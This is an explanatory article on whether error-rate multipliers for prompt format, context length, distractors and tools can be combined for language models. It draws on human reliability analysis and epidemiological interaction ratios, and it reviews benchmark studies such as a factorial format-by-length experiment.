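# How prompt format, context and tools jointly affect language model error rates

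## Error-rate multipliers and what it means for conditions to interact

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers a request by continuing the text it receives. That text, called the prompt, contains the request and anything the surrounding software adds, such as standing instructions, documents or search results. The error rate is the share of attempts that fail under a stated scoring rule. The same model's error rate varies with the layout of the prompt, the amount of text it has to read, the irrelevant material around the answer, and the tools and software it works with. Each of these features is a condition, and each setting of a condition is a level. For example, table and prose are levels of layout, and 1,000 and 128,000 tokens are levels of text length (a token is a word or part of a word).

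Many experiments vary one condition at a time, but a model in use is subject to all of them at once. This raises the question of whether we can calculate the error rate under several conditions from measurements of each one alone. Engineers who study human error faced the same problem decades ago, and most of their methods multiply a baseline error rate by a factor for each condition.

### The multiplier formula

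Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person, typically an operator in a nuclear power plant, gets a task wrong. The analyst starts from a base error probability for that type of task and adjusts it for the circumstances, which the field calls performance-shaping factors. A standard example is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in August 2005 as report NUREG/CR-6883. SPAR-H classifies each task as diagnosis or action and has eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each level of a factor has a multiplier. Boring and Blackman describe the levels as typically standing for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, with some factors also having levels for better-than-nominal performance. *Neural Network Based Human Reliability Analysis Method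 in Production Systems* (Jamshidi and Sadeghi, 2021) reproduces a table of the multipliers, in which barely enough available time multiplies the error probability by 10, more than five times the necessary time multiplies it by 0.1, and more than fifty times the necessary time multiplies it by 0.01.

The formula is then

error probability = base probability × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈

where each m is the multiplier for one factor. A task with a base probability of 0.001, barely enough time (10) and one other factor at 5 comes out at 0.05. The substantive assumption is that the 10 stays 10 whatever the other seven factors are doing. Conditions with this property are separable.

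Even for humans, the support for that assumption is weak. The NRC commissioned a review of it, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, for which Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight specialists, most of whom had developed human reliability analysis methods. They generally described multiplication as a historical convention, and all but one thought that the factors depend on one another. According to SPAR-H's own guidance, nobody knows whether its eight factors are independent.

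Jamshidi and Sadeghi's data provide a small, rough check. In a lathe workshop with three workers, they assigned multipliers for all eight factors to fifteen jobs and measured how often each job failed over at least 100 repetitions. The product of the eight multipliers ranges from 0.025 for the mildest job to 375,000 for the harshest, a ratio of 15 million, but the failure rates for those two jobs were 3% and 20%. This mismatch is weak evidence about nuclear operators, because a lathe workshop is very different from a control room and the multipliers came from published tables rather than from these workers. It does illustrate that a product of eight multipliers can vary far more than actual failure rates.

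The main reason to want the same formula for a language model is the number of combinations. Four conditions with five levels each make 625 combinations, or cells, for a single model, and each cell may need more than one run. If the conditions are separable, one baseline and sixteen multipliers describe all 625. A developer could then measure a model on a short, tidy benchmark and estimate its error rate in a long, messy deployment that nobody has tested. Baweja and colleagues call for systematic experiments on factors in combination, perhaps three at a time. Such experiments are slow and expensive with plant operators but comparatively cheap with language models, so separability can be tested directly.

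### Four kinds of condition

Prompt format means a prompt's layout and wording, which can change while the task content stays the same. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests five models on four layouts: markdown (text with simple symbols for headings and lists), plain text, continuous prose, and tables. The facts in its reference material are invented so that no model can have memorised them.

Context length is the amount of text given to the model. The questions in the benchmark *CorpusQA* (2026) require analysis of a whole body of documents. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 80.19 out of 100 with 128,000 tokens of documents and 50.73 with a million. If we count the missing points as errors, the error rates are about 20% and 49%, so the multiplier for the longer context is roughly 2.5.

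A distractor is material that the task does not need and that may mislead the model. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) includes a mild case, in which the added text is ordinary and was not written to mislead. The paper gives models conflicting instructions, first as bare lines and then inside realistic text consisting of a prompt of about 200 words from the operator (whoever deploys the model), a user request, a file and a page of saved notes. When the operator's instruction came first, models in OpenAI's open gpt-oss family followed it in 76 to 85% of trials with bare lines, but in only 46 to 70% of trials with the surrounding text.

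The last kind covers tools and the scaffold, the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tools and determines when to stop. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents (models that act through tools) under three disturbances: tools that time out or return errors, tool interfaces with renamed parameters or reordered fields, and reworded prompts. For each disturbance, they divide the agent's accuracy by its baseline accuracy. These ratios are about as close as AI evaluation comes to a SPAR-H table, though they measure success rather than error, and the researchers average them instead of multiplying them. Each ratio comes from one disturbance at a time, so it remains open how accuracy changes when a tool times out and the prompt is also reworded.

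### Two conditions at once

A hypothetical model has a 2% error rate on short, well-formatted prompts. Long context alone raises the rate to 4%, and poor format alone raises it to 6%.

| | Good format | Poor format |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | p₀₀ = 2% | p₀₁ = 6% |
| Long context | p₁₀ = 4% | p₁₁ = ? |

Long context has a multiplier of 2 and poor format a multiplier of 3, so the multiplier formula puts the empty cell at 2% × 2 × 3 = 12%. Suppose that the experiment returns 8%. The usual measure of the discrepancy, which VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, set out for epidemiologists, is the interaction ratio

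R = (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁)

Here R = (0.08 × 0.02) / (0.04 × 0.06) = 0.67. R is also the ratio of two multipliers. Long context multiplies the error rate by 2 under good format (2% to 4%) and by 1.33 under poor format (6% to 8%), and 1.33 / 2 = 0.67. When R = 1, each condition has the same multiplier at both levels of the other, and the two conditions are separable. Otherwise they interact, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on the other. The combination is worse than the separate multipliers imply when R is above 1, and less bad when R is below 1.

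VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer as their example. The risk was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. R is 0.78, so smoking and asbestos together raise the risk less than multiplying their separate multipliers would predict, but the combined risk is still far higher than adding their separate increases would predict. Whether the two hazards count as reinforcing each other therefore depends on which prediction the combined risk is compared with.

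### The choice of scale

That is a general difficulty. To say that two conditions do not interact, one has to say how non-interacting conditions combine, and there are several reasonable rules. One can multiply error rates. One can add the increases in probability: 2 points for long context and 4 for poor format, on top of the original 2%. One can add log-odds, where the odds are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error; this amounts to multiplying odds, and it is what the common statistical model called logistic regression does. Or one can multiply success rates, in the spirit of Rabanser and colleagues' ratios. For the invented model the rules give these results:

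| Rule for combining | Predicted error rate with both conditions | R if the prediction comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply error rates | 12% | 1 |
| Add log-odds | 11.5% | 0.96 |
| Add probabilities | 8% | 0.67 |
| Multiply success rates | 7.9% | 0.66 |

An observed error rate of 8% therefore shows a sizeable interaction if the analyst multiplies error rates, almost none if they multiply success rates, and none if they add probabilities, even though the model's behavior is the same in all three cases.

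More data cannot remove the disagreement between the multiplied and added predictions either. The gap between them is always (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) / p₀₀, in this case 0.02 × 0.04 / 0.02, or 4 percentage points. It is zero only if one of the conditions has no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that when both conditions have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that "an interaction exists" gives very little information.

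Human reliability analysts have not settled on a scale either. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents a newer NRC method in which 17 of the 20 factors combine by addition. The analyst subtracts 1 from each multiplier, adds up the results, adds 1 to the sum and multiplies the base probability by the total. Multipliers of 2 and 3 give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which raises the invented model's error rate from 2% to 8%, where SPAR-H would raise it to 12%. The NRC has begun to use the newer method and has been exploring a move away from SPAR-H for some of its risk assessments.

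The word "independent" adds to the confusion. SPAR-H multiplies its factors because it treats them as independent, while Baweja and colleagues argue that independent factors should be added and that multiplication may suit factors that are not independent. Each position is coherent on its own scale. Baweja and colleagues also report that existing experiments on people give somewhat mixed results but lean towards addition, which would mean R values below 1.

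R is the right measure of whether multipliers work, since it tests exactly what the multiplier formula assumes, but it is not always the right measure for deciding what to fix. Suppose the invented model does reach 12%, so that R = 1. Repairing the format then prevents 40 errors per thousand short prompts (6% down to 2%) and 80 per thousand long ones (12% down to 4%). An engineer with time to repair only one set of prompts should choose the long ones, but a report of "no interaction" would not show that. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with the example of removing asbestos from smokers' homes first.

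### Crossovers

No change of scale can remove a crossover interaction, in which the better option under one condition is the worse option under another. Suppose tables produce 4% errors and prose 6% in short contexts, but tables produce 12% and prose 8% in long ones. Taking logarithms, odds or any other transformation that keeps larger numbers larger can change the size of these differences, but not which format has the higher error rate in each context. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial in which patients under 50 with low levels of a certain hormone receptor did better on the treatment without the drug tamoxifen, while everyone else did better on the one with it.

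Crossovers are the worst case for an analyst with a table of multipliers. The multiplier for switching from tables to prose is 1.5 in short contexts and 0.67 in long ones. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, these cancel to give a multiplier of 1. Judged by its main effect (its effect averaged over the levels of the other condition), format therefore appears not to matter, even though it changes the error rate in both short and long contexts. Some scoring rules make crossovers harder to see. Rabanser and colleagues cap their ratios at 1, which is sensible for a measure of robustness, but a disturbance that improves accuracy then gets the same score as one that has no effect.

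Small samples can also produce reversals by chance. To check for this with two groups, VanderWeele and Knol describe computing a 90% confidence interval for the effect in each group and accepting a crossover only if one interval is entirely above zero and the other is entirely below.

### Floors and ceilings

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, but applying multipliers to a baseline rate can give a result that does. With a baseline of 40%, multipliers of 2 and 3 give 240%. The multiplier of 3 alone gives 120%, so it must have come from an easier task with a lower baseline. This problem is well known in human reliability analysis. SPAR-H includes a correction for it, and in simulations by Baweja and colleagues, even the additive IDHEAS-ECA formula exceeded 100% in between about 1% and nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of failure.

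The SPAR-H correction is worth a closer look. With a base probability p and a combined multiplier M, it replaces pM by

pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

With p = 0.4 and M = 6, the result is 80% instead of 240%. The odds of error under this formula are exactly M times the base odds. Besides preventing impossible values, the correction therefore moves the calculation from the probability scale to the odds scale, where a multiplier of 2 no longer doubles the error rate. At a baseline of 40%, it raises the rate to 57%.

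The 100% ceiling on error rates also creates interactions. Suppose the error rate is 30% at baseline, 60% with long context and 90% with poor format. Even if every attempt fails when the two conditions are combined, R cannot exceed (1 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.56. An experimenter would find an interaction that comes only from the ceiling. On the log-odds scale, the predicted error rate for the combined conditions is 97%, so a result near 97% would show no interaction. The practical ceiling is lower on multiple-choice tests, since a model that guesses among four options fails about 75% of the time.

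Ceilings can also hide effects. On *CorpusQA*, the open model MiniMax-M1-80k scored 11.63 at a million tokens, an error rate of about 88%. No further condition can then have a multiplier above 1.13, so a bad format that doubled the errors at a shorter length would appear almost harmless. Floors can hide effects too. If a test is so easy that the model makes no errors in any cell, all conditions look harmless. If only the baseline error rate is zero, the multipliers are undefined because they divide by it. A value of R is therefore hard to interpret without the four error rates used to calculate it.

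### Interaction with what?

The discussion so far covers two conditions and one model on one task. A table of multipliers depends on further assumptions and can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse.

If conditions interact, R differs from 1 and the product is wrong even for the model and task the multipliers came from. Long contexts, for example, usually contain more irrelevant material, so an analyst who applies separate multipliers for length and distractors may count the same difficulty twice. The NRC's guidance for IDHEAS-ECA warns human reliability analysts about this kind of double counting.

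Conditions may interact with the task. Jamshidi and Sadeghi object to SPAR-H because it gives scarce time the same weight in every system and environment, and they think the weight should vary. In *CorpusQA*, the effect of context length can be hard to separate from the effect of the task, because a million tokens of documents probably give the model more to combine as well as more to read. A multiplier of 2.5 from that benchmark therefore need not apply to finding one sentence in a long file.

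Conditions may also interact with the model. In *Position, Role or Label?*, realistic surrounding text weakened the operator's instruction on gpt-oss. Across Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, with each model's step-by-step thinking switched on or off, the same change weakened the instruction in 5 of 14 cases and strengthened it in 3, with an interval that excluded zero in each of those eight. Because the effect changes direction between models, which is called a crossover, no single multiplier for surrounding text could be right even in direction. Medical researchers often call this effect modification. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) uses that term when a drug works differently in people with a particular gene, and uses "interaction" when the effect of two drugs taken together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

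A "yes" to one of these questions does not settle the others, and averaging across models can make one kind of interaction look like another. Suppose two models each have a 2% baseline error rate. Poor format multiplies model A's error rate by six and long context has no effect on it, while the reverse is true for model B. Each model's error rate is 12% when both conditions apply, so R is exactly 1 for both models. Averaging the two models' error rates gives 2% at baseline, 7% for each condition alone and 12% for both together, so the pooled R is 0.49. A study that published only these averages would report a strong interaction between format and context length, although neither model has one and the models differ only in which condition affects them.

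## Experiments that change only the prompt format or only the context

An experiment that changes one condition and keeps the rest fixed gives the error-rate multiplier for that condition. Before asking whether these multipliers can be combined, it helps to know how large they are and how much they depend on the scoring rule, the task and the model.

### Prompt format

The best-known early result is from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar of prompt layouts that differ in the punctuation after field names, capitalization, spacing and the numbering of answer options, but not in wording. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten layouts and computed the spread in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the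 largest was 76 points, on Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B.

Those models are long obsolete, and 76 points is the most extreme result from a large number of task and model combinations. The paper's finding about comparisons between models is more relevant today. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points under a different layout. Layouts that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

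Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, used nearly the same tasks (52 of them) to compare remedies on eight newer open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their baseline was a prompt with two worked examples. The most successful remedy, batch calibration, corrects for a model's general preference for some answers by subtracting each answer's average log-probability over a batch of questions. It reduced the spread significantly on six of the eight models. Averaging the model's probabilities over several layouts did so on four, and fine-tuning on varied layouts on only one. But when the researchers changed the test data so that one answer was correct 90% of the time, batch calibration's performance fell more than that of any other method, because it assumes roughly balanced answers.

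They also ran two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. The last column below converts their spreads into approximate multipliers, assuming the median accuracy is midway between the accuracies of the best and worst layouts.

| Model | Median accuracy | Spread (points) | Error rate, worst layout ÷ best layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 | 1.6 |
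| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 have almost the same error rate on these tasks, but the spread across layouts is about six times as large for Qwen. With such similar error rates, the choice between probabilities, odds and ratios cannot explain the difference. Some of GPT-4.1's 3.2-point spread may be noise, because a spread is never negative and chance variation inflates it. On some individual tasks, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 both had spreads of 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several layouts cut the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3.

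### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A change of layout can change a model's score without making its answers worse. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and compared two ways of scoring. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions, which Sclar and colleagues used for their main results, takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the written answer and judges whether it matches the correct one.

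Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

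In Hua and colleagues' experiment, a second judge model gave nearly identical scores and human annotators mostly agreed with the judge, which suggests that the judge was not simply lenient or erratic. A judge is itself a prompted language model, so its scores may depend on how it is prompted. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark for this sensitivity. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge. Stable results therefore seem to depend on good scoring, whether or not a language model does it.

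Seleznyov and colleagues also found that the scoring method had a large effect, but in the opposite direction. Gemma 2 9B's scores varied little across layouts when they compared the probabilities of the answer options (a standard deviation of about 1.5 points), but varied much more when the model had to write an answer that exactly matched the expected text (about 16 points). The two worked examples in their prompts may explain this, since they show the model what an answer should look like. How sensitive a model appears to be to layout can depend on how well the scoring method fits the prompt.

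Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured scoring failures directly. He tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five sets of instructions for the form of the answer, such as a bare answer or JSON, a format that programs can read. The gap between the best and worst forms averaged 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. Most of Phi-4's gap came from output that the scoring program could not read. When the prompt asked for only JSON, 85% of Phi-4's outputs began with a code-block marker, and the program could extract an answer from only 2.8% of them. Mehta limited outputs to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for anything besides the answer, so the experiment probably overstates how often this happens in practice.

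Whether to call such failures artifacts depends on who receives the answer. A person would ignore the extra marker, but a program that expects plain JSON may crash. For a risk analyst, the sensible course is to split the error rate in two:

error rate = share unreadable + share readable × error rate among readable answers

Format can affect both formatting errors and wrong answers, and the two need different remedies. Software that restricts the model to valid JSON while it writes can nearly eliminate formatting errors, but it does not make the answers correct.

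Prompt format can affect error rates even when scoring problems cause few of the errors. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven open models more than 60 million questions about whether a short list contains a given item. The scorer only had to find a yes or a no, and it failed to find one in 0.14% of answers. The average error rate was 1.4%, so unreadable answers explain only about a tenth of the errors. Error rates still varied with the wording of the question and the order of the items. Some models did better when the list came before the item in question, and others when it came after.

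Hua and colleagues' human check supports the same conclusion. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all twelve templates. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, 88% of the questions got the same verdict with every template. On GPQA Diamond, which has very hard science questions, only 52% did, so for almost half the questions Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. Guessing probably accounts for many of these changes, since the questions are far beyond a model of that size, but they show that a stable average can hide unstable answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rephrasing the questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 76.3% to 73.7%, and proposes a stricter measure that counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every phrasing. The average is enough for estimating the overall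 failure rate, but the stricter figure is more relevant to someone who will ask an important question only once.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models. It altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

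| Model | Typos and spacing inside the text | Padding around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases etc. | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding here means characters such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. It harmed Llama 3.1 8B more than any other alteration did, while paraphrase did not harm that model at all. GPT-5 lost much more to paraphrase than to padding. The individual numbers should be read with some caution because Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, asked for answers as single letters (so the scoring objection may still apply) and used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

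### Context length and distractors

In *Context Rot* (July 2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models on inputs of increasing length. The three work at Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages to shorten a model's input. Chroma therefore benefits if customers believe that long inputs are unreliable. But it published the code, and researchers without that interest have found similar effects.

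The main experiment hides one sentence containing the answer in a long text and asks about it. The question and the sentence stay the same while the surrounding text grows, so length is the only thing that makes the task harder. Accuracy fell with length throughout, and fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, but all 18 models tested did better when the surrounding sentences were shuffled than when they read as normal prose.

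The team also added distractors, such as a sentence about the best writing advice from a professor when the question asked about advice from a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. This part of the study varies distractors and length together, so it can reveal an interaction between them. But the loss could also grow if distractors multiplied the error rate by the same factor at every length, as in the earlier example of repairing short and long prompts.

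With distractors present, Anthropic's Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while OpenAI's GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both count as errors, but a confident wrong answer is far worse in many uses.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that long inputs can lower accuracy even when the model can find the relevant information. They put the information needed for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between, and checked separately whether the model could recite the information word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its accuracy was still 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy still dropped, though by less, when they replaced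 the filler with blank space. It also dropped when they moved the information next to the question.

In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. Only the distance between the information and the question remained. These are the results for Llama with 30,000 masked tokens, converted to error rates:

| Task | No filler | 30,000 masked tokens | Multiplier |
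|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 3.0% | 53.0% | 17.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9% | 33.5% | 2.4 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 37.2% | 58.3% | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.7% | 92.7% | 2.2 |

The model, the length and the filler are the same in every row, but the multiplier ranges from 1.6 to almost 18. Part of the variation comes from the ceiling, since the multiplier for HumanEval could not have exceeded 2.3. The four odds multipliers also differ, at about 36, 3.1, 2.4 and 17, so no single "length multiplier" holds across tasks for this model.

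Blank filler lowered commercial models' scores less, though not uniformly. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. Claude's reported loss of 67.6 points on MMLU would be the largest effect by far, but it needs checking because the paper gives identical Claude results for two tasks and is inconsistent about which version it tested.

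Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model copies out the relevant information, then solves the problem from that copy alone. For the small open model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, this cut the error rate from 29.4% to 23.8% without filler and from 64.5% to 33.3% with about 26,000 tokens of filler. The remedy thus multiplied the error rate by 0.81 without filler and 0.52 with it, which gives an interaction ratio R of 0.64. Testing only on short problems would have greatly underestimated the benefit.

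The effect of length also depends on the task for larger models, and at much shorter lengths. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) extended inputs from 256 to 2,048 tokens by adding unrelated passages. GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 42.5% to 69.5% (1.6 times) on HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, and from 36.5% to 43.0% (1.2 times) on SQuAD, where the answer is in one place. The study is small, with 200 questions per benchmark, and it counts correct answers as errors if they are worded differently from the reference answer.

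The most recent evidence, from *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), initially seems more reassuring about long inputs. Models received descriptions of scientific papers and their reference lists, buried in unrelated text. They had to say whether a chain of citations connected two papers, choose which of four papers was connected to a given paper, or count all the papers connected to a given paper. As the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

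This is weak evidence that length has become harmless. There were at most 100 questions per setting. If Gemini answered all 100 at each length, its error rate rose by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 2.0, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a doubling of errors. Luna's score had less room to fall, because it got none of the counting questions right, and those made up about a third of the test. Guessing alone would score about 25% overall. The shortest input was also already 200,000 tokens long. Du and colleagues saw much of the damage within the first few thousand tokens, and any such damage here would be present in every result. The two results also don't show that the models react differently to length. Showing that would require testing the difference between the two changes, and Gemini's change could itself be due to chance.

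Tran and Saparov also found that the type of distractor mattered little. Across computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages and unconnected groups of papers, accuracy was 41–50% for Luna, 38–46% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B and 72–88% for Gemini. Only Gemini's results varied more than chance would suggest, and no pair of types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. But every input contained enough distractors to fill 200,000 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have done with none. Most of the distractors were also plainly irrelevant, unlike the near-miss answers in Hong and colleagues' study.

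### The limits of changing one condition

An experiment that changes one condition estimates that condition's multiplier with all other conditions at their reference levels. In the earlier two-by-two table, a format experiment measures p₀₀ and p₀₁, and a context experiment measures p₀₀ and p₁₀. Neither measures p₁₁, the error rate when both change, and a larger sample only makes the estimates of the other three rates more precise. Experiments that vary only the number of tools an agent can use have the same limitation.

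Experiments that change only the format and those that change only the context often have different baselines, so multiplying their effects can be misleading. For GPT-4.1, the results above give an error multiplier of about 1.1 for the worst layout and 1.6 for a longer context. The 1.1 comes from short classification prompts with two worked examples, and the 1.6 from a single layout on HotpotQA. Their product, about 1.8, therefore doesn't describe any setting in which someone has tested the model.

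Tran and Saparov reduce the dependence on one reference level by randomly choosing the values of the other variables, such as the number of citation steps and the type of question, for each example. Their estimates are therefore main effects, averaged over a mixture of situations. These averages are useful if the mixture resembles real use, but they change with the mixture. For example, Luna's performance would have had more room to decline if the test had contained no counting questions. Opposite effects can also cancel in the average, as in the earlier example of tables and prose.

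It is also hard to change only one condition. Different layouts have different lengths, so a format experiment can also vary length slightly. Mehta padded his prompts with spaces to prevent this, and the average format effect was almost the same (39.1 and 39.4 points) when he kept only the groups of prompts whose lengths were within 5% of one another. In context experiments, text added for length may also distract the model. Dhara and Sheth's filler came from the same datasets as their questions, so their multipliers probably reflect both length and distraction. Du and colleagues' masked filler separates the two effects much better, but it is unlike anything a user would send.

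These experiments can reveal interactions with the model if researchers repeat them on several models. The model is then a second condition, and every combination of model and level has its own measured error rate. For example, in a further test, Tran and Saparov added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, stating that none of the papers was connected, which was always wrong. Luna's error rate rose from 32% to 86% and Qwen3.5-35B's from 28% to 85%, because both models chose the new option most of the time. Gemini-3.8-Flash stayed at 3%. The added option multiplied the error rate by about 3 for two of the models and by 1 for the third, so an analyst would need a separate multiplier for each model even before combining this change with any other condition.

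## Experiments that cross prompt format with context length and distractors

To measure two conditions together, an experimenter has to run every combination of their chosen levels, which is called a factorial design. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026), Netanel Eliav crosses prompt format with context length, and separately crosses format with the number of instructions and their place in the prompt. Other researchers have crossed distractors with their position, with context length or with the amount of reasoning a question needs. Several of these experiments show large interactions, but many of their combinations have so few answers that chance could explain the details.

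### Format and context length

Eliav wrote a program that generates the Book of Veyra, a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. The program presents the same facts as markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and cuts each version at six lengths, from a nominal 2,000 tokens to 512,000. Each model answered 20 recall questions three times, giving 60 answers for each combination of format and length. The questions ask for details such as the name of the star in a certain system, so guessing almost never succeeds. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at up to 512,000 tokens, but stopped at 128,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open Qwen models (27B and 35B) because that was the longest version that fit their context windows.

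Up to 64,000 tokens, recall was between 98% and 100% for every model in every format. Clear differences between formats first appear at 128,000. These are the error rates in the five cases that Eliav singles out:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, 128,000 | 18.3% | 61.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
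| Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 33.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| Gemini Flash, 256,000 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini Flash, 512,000 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |

Claude Haiku had the largest gap, 48 points between plain text and prose or tables. Plain text multiplied its error rate by 4.6 at 128,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens there were too few errors to estimate any format multiplier, so a developer who tested formats only up to that length would have missed the effect.

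Before running the experiment, Eliav had written down two plausible outcomes: that the three line-by-line formats would all beat prose, or that tables would beat everything else. Neither happened. Prose was among the best formats for Claude Haiku, and plain text was the worst format for Sonnet 5 at 256,000 tokens and the best at 512,000. (A later passage of the paper ranks tables among the worst formats in two of these cases, which contradicts the paper's own results table.)

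Eliav suggests that the gap between formats depends on how close a model is to the longest context it can actually use, because Sonnet 5's gap grew from 12 to 20 points between the two longest lengths while Gemini Flash's grew only from 5 to 7. This is hard to test, since the only sign that a model is near its limit is a rise in errors. Formats also can't differ much when a model makes almost no errors, and Gemini Flash's change from 5 to 7 points is a single answer out of 60.

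### The Sonnet 5 reversal as multipliers

For Sonnet 5, switching from markdown to plain text multiplies the error rate by 3.0 at 256,000 tokens (5% to 15%) and by 0.4 at 512,000 (33.3% to 13.3%). This is a crossover. Doubling the length multiplies the markdown error rate by 6.7. An analyst who had measured everything except plain text at 512,000 tokens would therefore predict

5% × 3.0 × 6.7 = 100%

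The measured rate was 13.3%, which makes the interaction ratio R 0.13. Adding log-odds instead predicts 63%, which is still far too high.

These numbers are weaker evidence of a real reversal than they appear, because the four cells contain only 3, 9, 20 and 8 errors and the three answers to each question are not independent. If the 60 answers in each cell were independent, the reversal on the log-odds scale would be about 2.9 times its standard error (z = 2.9), well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the repeated answers add no information, each cell effectively has 20 observations and z is about 1.6. The correct value is probably between these two.

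VanderWeele and Knol's stricter check, which requires the two effects to have intervals on opposite sides of zero, gives the same split verdict. These are 90% intervals for the plain-text error rate minus the markdown error rate, in percentage points:

| Assumption | 256,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 independent answers per cell | +1 to +19 | −32 to −8 |
| 20 independent answers per cell | −5 to +25 | −41 to +1 |

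The reversal passes the check in the first row and fails it in the second. Eliav has published the raw answers, so a question-by-question comparison of the two formats is possible and could narrow the intervals. But plain text and markdown are one of six possible pairs of formats, and two models were tested at up to 512,000 tokens. Picking the most striking reversal from these comparisons afterwards makes chance a more likely explanation than the z-values imply.

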